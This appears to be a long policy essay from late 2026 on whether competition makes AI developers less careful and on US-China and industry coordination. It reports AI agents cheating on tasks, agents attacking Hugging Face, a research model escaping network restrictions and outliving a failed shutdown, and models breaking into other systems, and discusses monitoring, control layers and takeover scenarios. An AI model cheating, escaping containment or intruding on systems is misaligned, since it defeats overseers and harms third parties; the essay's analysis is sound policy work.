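In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

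These insiders named competition as the cause, so the report is better evidence than a comparison of dates alone. But a shorter test isn't always a worse one. Software can run in an hour what once took a team a week, and a small update needs less study than a new generation of model. The important measure is how many serious problems the testers missed, or found too late to fix before the launch, and the dates don't show that.

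A later report is weaker evidence still. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* story that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the story is right, competition may not be the cause, because companies reorganise for many reasons.

### Comparing companies with one another

In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on their safety practices. The best grade was C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The institute supports a moratorium, which may make its grading harsher.

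The companies with the most capable models tended to get the best grades. This fits the race models in which companies that are behind take more risks, but the leaders may also score better because they can afford more safety staff. A poor grade for every company doesn't show that competition is the cause either, because perhaps nobody knows how to control such systems yet.

Gray Swan, a security company, measured the models instead of the companies. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in early December, it reported how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios:

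| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best and worst of these differ almost eightyfold, although the companies compete in the same market. Two Google models differ nearly eightfold, which competition between companies can't easily explain unless it puts much more pressure on some kinds of model than on others. The figures show that a company can compete at the frontier without selling an agent that cheats half the time.

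Competition should reduce failures that customers notice and will pay to avoid. If an AI agent fakes a test result, for example, a business that discovers the fakery can buy from another company. But competition gives companies much less reason to prevent a rare disaster whose victims would mostly be people other than their customers.

The two kinds of safety do overlap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, so training that reduces ordinary cheating might also have made that attack less likely. But a low rate in 25 scenarios is weak evidence about a system with more ability, more time and thousands of collaborators.

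Expert opinion can't establish whether competition makes developers and governments less careful. Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, who gave competitive dynamics the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, 3.49 out of 5. But the description they received already included the idea that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their ratings can't be used to test whether it does.

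### Pauses that a simple race would not predict

Semafor reported in early 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted any company could slow down without help from regulators, but OpenAI then slowed down twice in two months without that help.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models meant for release. It also put its largest frontier run on hold.

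OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, although it needs about 20% more computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about 17% less for everything else, which is a serious disadvantage in a race. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model. If so, a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

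The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and decided to restart that model from scratch.

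These pauses are evidence that restraint is possible despite rivalry. Ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI described pausing as a competitive disadvantage. However, the pauses were short. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, and a company made no progress during both pauses, about 25 days in total, the longest tasks its models could finish would be about 15% shorter than without the pauses. With a six-month delay, they would be about a third as long as without the delay. OpenAI accepted something like the smaller loss, after public embarrassments, one of which had led to a Senate investigation. It had also launched Astra by 11 September.

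Companies have held models back as well. In 2019, when it had few close rivals, OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. A company can still use a model it withholds from the public to speed up its own research, so this caution limits misuse but may not slow the race.

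The same companies now ask for shared limits. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed such limits in November. We would expect these proposals from companies that want to be more careful but fear doing it alone, but also from leading companies that hope to burden their challengers.

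Investors, however, press companies not to slow down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes the situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma and notes that AI shares fell in the week when the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. The fall suggests that shareholders expected caution to cost money. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing.

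### Do companies copy one another's safety practices?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the press can have a similar effect, though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

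The mechanism is plausible because a small number of researchers are extremely valuable to these companies and many of them worry about safety. But Amodei describes his own company's strategy from memory, and he names no practice that a rival adopted for this reason.

Safety frameworks are the best example of copying. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks share features such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the frameworks for legislation.

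Rivalry wasn't the only reason these frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including several of the 11, promised governments that they would publish them. Companies can also copy weaker terms. OpenAI announced its clause about rivals in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its strongest commitments depend on competitors. The order of events doesn't prove that one led to the other, but it shows that a document can spread through an industry while its promises become more conditional.

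In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies will keep to voluntary practices that get in their way. He objects, for example, to Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have power because governments send them, whereas evaluators who sit beside far better-paid engineers will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. His objection is strongest for evaluators who can only advise. They can still publish what they find, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's risk report, but a company can always stop inviting them.

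### Rivalry with China in American policy

American politicians and companies often cite China when they argue against restrictions on AI. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. OpenAI cited competition from China in March 2025 when it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws.

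This shows that rivalry is a popular argument, but not that rivalry changes decisions. A company that dislikes a rule because of its cost has an incentive to cite competition with China instead, and many of the same politicians oppose regulation in industries where no foreign rival is close. The argument also doesn't always persuade legislators. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws relied on it heavily, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

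But the government's most forceful intervention slowed deployment. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The government would hardly have taken a leading American company's best models off the market for 19 days if it cared only about staying ahead of China.

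The episode is still hard to interpret. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so rivalry may have been a reason to restrict the models. The government was also in conflict with Anthropic over the military use of the company's systems. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court found in August that one government measure against the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, but an appeals court later upheld a parallel measure.

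Rivalry between states can apparently make a government stricter about who gets a model and more relaxed about how fast companies build the next one. Only the stricter control over access was visible in June. Limits on release do little to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Two Soviet accidents

Historians know much more about the Cold War than outsiders know about AI companies' launch decisions. One accident in the Soviet missile programme bears directly on whether a race makes people careless.

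In October 1960 the Soviet Union was rushing to finish the R-16, a missile that could reach the United States. Engineers found a fuel leak and electrical faults in the first one after fueling it. The safe course was to drain it and send it back for repair, which would have taken weeks. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, instead ordered repairs on the launch pad and sat nearby to watch. An engine fired by mistake, and the explosion killed Nedelin and roughly a hundred others.

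Haste clearly added to the danger here, because a commander overrode a precaution that his engineers understood. It is a little less clear that rivalry caused the haste, because officials also wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, and two Soviet design teams were competing with each other. The government hid the accident until 1989, so other countries' rocket engineers could not learn from it.

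The other case is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspection. The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, and it signed the convention along with the Soviet Union and other states. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, and many of its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

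In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later said that workers had failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Rivalry helps explain why the plant existed, and suspicion kept the arms race going after one side had left it. But workers in factories with no rivals make the same kind of mistake, so the accident is much weaker evidence that competition makes people careless.

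AI differs from both cases. Rocket engineers knew that a fuelled missile could explode, whereas AI developers disagree about which precautions are necessary. A missile explosion mostly kills people near the launch pad, which gives those in charge a personal reason to be careful. Biological weapons had no customers, while companies can sell AI to almost everyone, so giving it up would cost far more. AI companies are also more open than Soviet weapons laboratories were. They publish test results, and their employees can resign and talk to reporters, which may expose carelessness sooner.

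### Data that would settle the question

Economists have isolated the effect of competition on care in at least one industry. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose which garage tests their car. Garages with more local competitors were more lenient. The drivers wanted to pass, and the pollution harmed other people. Competition between AI companies should likewise be most dangerous when customers want less care and the harm falls on others.

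A similar study of AI would need private records from several developers. Each company would have to disclose when each model was ready for testing, which tests its staff planned and finished, and which serious problems remained at launch. Researchers could then compare launches that came just after a rival's release with launches at quieter times. Because rivals choose their own release dates, this comparison would come much closer to isolating the effect of competition than a ranking of companies does. Researchers would still have to account for whether each launch was a minor update or a new generation.

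Finding out whether competition makes developers less careful could take years. Suppose four companies each launch six models a year, and half of the launches follow a rival's release. If competition shifts testing by one standard deviation, which is a very large effect, a study would need about 34 launches, or a year and a half of records, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect half as large would need about 128 launches, or more than five years of records. Companies could shorten the wait by sharing the records they already hold of past launches.

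Records of pauses would also be useful, especially if they showed whether a company resumed work because it had verified its repairs or because a competitor was about to launch. To study governments, researchers would need the internal advice behind decisions such as the June withdrawal, and officials may keep that advice secret for decades.

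## How much international coordination exists at the end of 2026?

Several heads of AI companies have said that they would slow down if their rivals did too. By December 2026, those rivals and the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about slowing down. There is therefore now some international coordination on AI development, though still very little.

Coordination can involve sharing information, setting common standards, limiting what the parties develop, and verifying that everyone is complying. Sharing information alone may be useful, but it leaves every developer free to build whatever it likes.

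### The American and Chinese governments

The United States and China held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start new ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to take part, but it doesn't justify accepting limits.

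Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiations are an unusual setting for talks on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side on AI, is also negotiating over tariffs, and either government could break off the AI talks over an unrelated trade dispute.

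A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people. Xinhua, China's state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

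Nobody has explained publicly how the incident channel will work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If one American company's AI agents attacked another American company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American officials could reasonably call it a domestic matter even if Chinese officials reasonably wanted to know about it.

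Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no equivalent rule yet.

The two leaders also want different things from the talks. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that in September Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi gives up less by urging safeguards, since the country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the one ahead.

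They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety.

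The main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. In the same sentence, Bessent referred to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", and the second phrase could exclude most of what drones do. He also didn't explain whether involvement would include, for example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets and may have no real chance to notice a mistake.

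Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 5 December, the Shenzhen understanding is the latest they have reached on AI.

### How rival companies came to ask for a slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all backed some form of slowdown. Earlier in the year, some of them had doubted that a slowdown was possible without regulators.

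The change followed a series of accidents at several companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these disclosures, which made it hard to dismiss the problem as OpenAI's carelessness.

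In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest argument for slowing down. He wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would count as a catastrophe in the MIT survey, but not under Cernev's much higher threshold.

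Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. By comparison, OpenAI's pauses this year lasted only weeks.

Sam Altman of OpenAI was considering a joint pause. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, signed the best-known open letter asking for one in March 2023 and launched xAI later that year. A chief executive's support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that his company will slow down.

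Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance AI.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

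Only the first step has led to a commitment. Anthropic promised to take it alone, and Amodei reported in November that outside evaluators had started work. But a company can withdraw a unilateral promise, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitment to pause. The second step faces a legal obstacle as well as a commercial one. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support, probably because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

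His November essay turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier AI as a whole. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Such a law, which Congress has not passed, would limit development, but only at companies that American courts can reach.

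Amodei still opposes a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed legislation but objects that Anthropic drives the race by competing to lead it, and that even the industry's best safety practices are far from good enough. Amodei's plan consists of one company's promise and a set of proposals to governments.

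### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text is one page long, excluding signatures.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

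- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. This includes biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
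- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This reasonably describes how a careful company would manage a known danger. Its coverage of training is a strength, since the model mainly behind the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. But none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one. The document also contains no call for a slowdown, though the companies' leaders signed it in the same month that they called for one.

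The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they will help write the standards that their auditors apply. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but set out no plan for doing so. Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive by 20 November, and it is unclear how long a moral promise lasts after the person who made it leaves.

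Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people doing some of what the second layer requires, and the problem was how executives responded to their warnings. The board committee could help with that only if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

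The accord would not be international coordination in the ordinary sense even if every signatory kept its commitments, because all six companies are American. No Chinese developer signed it, and no other government did.

The same is true of the executive order Trump issued in June. It calls for a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it says it creates no licensing requirement. The government has other ways to pressure companies, as it showed that month when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Bessent was then about to discuss exchanging testing methods with China, so the administration may tell a rival government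 things about its tests that it has not told the American public.

### The United Nations and the safety institutes

The United Nations arrangements include far more countries but impose almost no obligations on them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI each year but do not recommend policies, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

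The panel might still be useful. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and in the race models, such disagreement makes restraint harder. A report that Chinese and American scientists both accept could reduce that disagreement. But the panel depends on the information that companies and governments choose to reveal.

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, do more technical work. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, launched a network to link the institutes. China is not a member. The institutes have tested the same models together, partly to find out why their results differed, which is necessary groundwork for any common standard. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word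 "safety". Its members have no power over one another or over companies in other countries.

European law comes closest to a binding international standard. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

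After 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

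The Pentagon is moving faster than the diplomats. DefenseScoop reported in December that the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline.

### Export controls

Governments do impose strict cross-border limits on AI, but on one another rather than jointly. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own.

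These controls limit development in a narrow sense, since they probably slow Chinese developers, but they don't slow American ones, and the administration presents them as a way to stay ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said the new chip curbs would test the improved relations between the two countries.

Amodei backs three American bills that would strengthen the controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Its sponsors want to catch smugglers, but inspectors might one day use the same technology to check compliance with an international agreement.

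China has proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" reports that the list would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It would exempt anything already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI", exporters of listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

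If Beijing used these rules to stop companies from releasing models with dangerous skills, it could reduce misuse in other countries too. But it cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and Chinese officials alone would decide what counts as dangerous.

### Which of the four steps have governments and companies taken?

| Arrangement | Who has to do something | What they have to do | What happens if they don't |
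| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-China incident channel | Both governments | Warn each other of serious incidents | No announced consequence |
| Shenzhen understanding | Both governments | Keep people involved in military decisions | No announced consequence |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Set up controls, outside audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |
| June executive order | Companies that volunteer | Give the US government early access to models | No penalty under the order, but the government has other powers |
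| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Give outsiders access much like that of employees | No legal penalty |
| UN panel and dialogue | No government or company | – | – |
| Network of safety institutes | No government or company | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer powerful models in the EU | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Fines |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Experts draft rules within two years | – |
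| US chip controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Keep advanced chips from Chinese users | Fines or prison |
| China's draft export controls | Chinese exporters | Register exports of listed technologies | Penalties under Chinese law |

The only arrangements with penalties are those that one government, or the EU, can enforce by itself. The United States and China have not accepted any penalty for breaking a promise to each other about AI.

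The two governments have started to share information but have not yet settled what they must report. Europe has common standards and American companies have voluntary ones, but no standard applies to both American and Chinese developers. No states have agreed to limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves. The Shenzhen understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but not how much of it they build. No state can check what is happening inside another's laboratories. The nearest thing to verification is the work of outside evaluators whom one company, Anthropic, has invited in.

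Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress on governance might become politically possible only after a crisis. The summer's accidents were a small test of this idea. They alarmed the industry but killed no one, and within three months they had helped bring about a hotline and a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Governments might do much more after a worse accident, but that could be too late to prevent the harm.

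## Would more coordination lower the risk?

A binding agreement between the United States and China would probably make AI safer if it covered the most dangerous work and both sides kept it. Many people doubt that they would, and some think the agreement would do more harm than good even if they did. These skeptics would rather keep a lead over China, deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them, or prepare society to withstand accidents.

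### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even a purely selfish government should prefer cooperation to a race. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something morally comparable, and describes five ways AI could cause one. AI systems with the wrong goals could take over, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could cause society to collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI.

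If engineers learned to make AI obey its users, that would remove only one of the five dangers, a takeover by disobedient systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each danger had an independent 5% chance of occurring. The chance of at least one would be about 23%, and removing one danger would lower it to about 19%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the real dangers may be linked. For instance, evidence that AI will stay obedient could make its misuse more likely.

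Racing could also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and learning that it is helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Supporters of faster development reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. But if competition doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

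Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the loser. Disarming a nuclear power might take AI many generations ahead of its own, and the loser could steal the leading model or attack the data centres running it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up the argument in a series of payoff tables that begins with a prisoner's dilemma and ends with an assurance problem. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Before the last revision, a government gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the government gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so anyone with the slightest doubt about the rival should still race. Restraint becomes worth the risk only after the last revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the ground that cooperation would make everyone safer. Their conclusion therefore depends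 on cooperation working well, and they don't estimate how likely governments are to achieve it.

One objection is that the rival may race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no government can be certain of this, and that racing makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a government should do if it were certain. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many leading models. The situation looks less reassuring now that both governments are restricting exports or planning to.

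### Keeping a lead

People who favour a lead fear that an agreement would restrain only the side that honours it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". China's first reaction to the September calls for a slowdown seemed to support this fear. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks China may change its mind if its own models start to look dangerous.

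A lead could also allow more time for caution. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might be able to spend six months of that time on safety, though he admitted that the plan might fail. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a close race. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in 2025 that chips and the tools for making them were the most important factor within American control, in testimony that was mainly about China's efforts to catch up. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

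The plan needs a long lead. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* estimated that China was only about six months behind in 2025. If the United States spent a quarter of that lead on safety, the same share as in Amodei's example, it would have about six weeks for that work. China could also steal the leading model and wipe out an advantage that chip controls had taken years to build.

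Supporters of a lead can reply that it helps in negotiations even if nobody uses it to improve safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for a longer American lead partly because it would give the United States more leverage over China. But *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The United States could then use its lead as a bargaining chip only if it were willing to give some of it up, which is what many supporters of a lead least want to do.

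The worry about one-sided restraint is justified if neither side can check whether the other is keeping its promise, but it is much weaker if both can. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require trust.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each government would threaten to wreck any rival project that looked like a bid for world domination. It would first spy on the project and might then secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Governments that expected this response would have little to gain from starting such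 a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would ban. They also oppose an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence, which they expect rivals to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest using an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people, as a trigger for sabotage. They also advise governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals lose hope of stopping them. A government that felt safe from sabotage would have less reason to hold back, and its rivals might turn to war.

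Critics think the system would be unstable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves in small steps, none of which is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch or clearly justifies an attack. Developers could rebuild a damaged data centre or hide a new one. Threats of sabotage may not be credible, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that governments could not clearly define or monitor the forbidden work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

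A rough calculation shows how dangerous poor information could be. Suppose a rival starts a real process of recursive AI self-improvement in one year out of 50. Spies would recognise it 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of alarms would be real. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit nearly three harmless projects for each dangerous one.

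Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments in a race would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that clear warnings, regular talks and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, the United States has never said how bad an attack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act.

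That is a fair answer for power grids, where the damage is obvious once it happens. The question is harder for AI research, because people hand it over to AI gradually. If the success rate of OpenAI's research agents keeps rising, a rival government will have to decide whether 60%, 80% or 95% is grounds for sabotage. Even OpenAI's staff might not know when their work had become recursive self-improvement.

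The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter governments. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, note that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions.

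Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM. It could buy time for safety research, but they expect more efficient methods to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs without an easy target. If defences against hacking improved before then, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a data centre.

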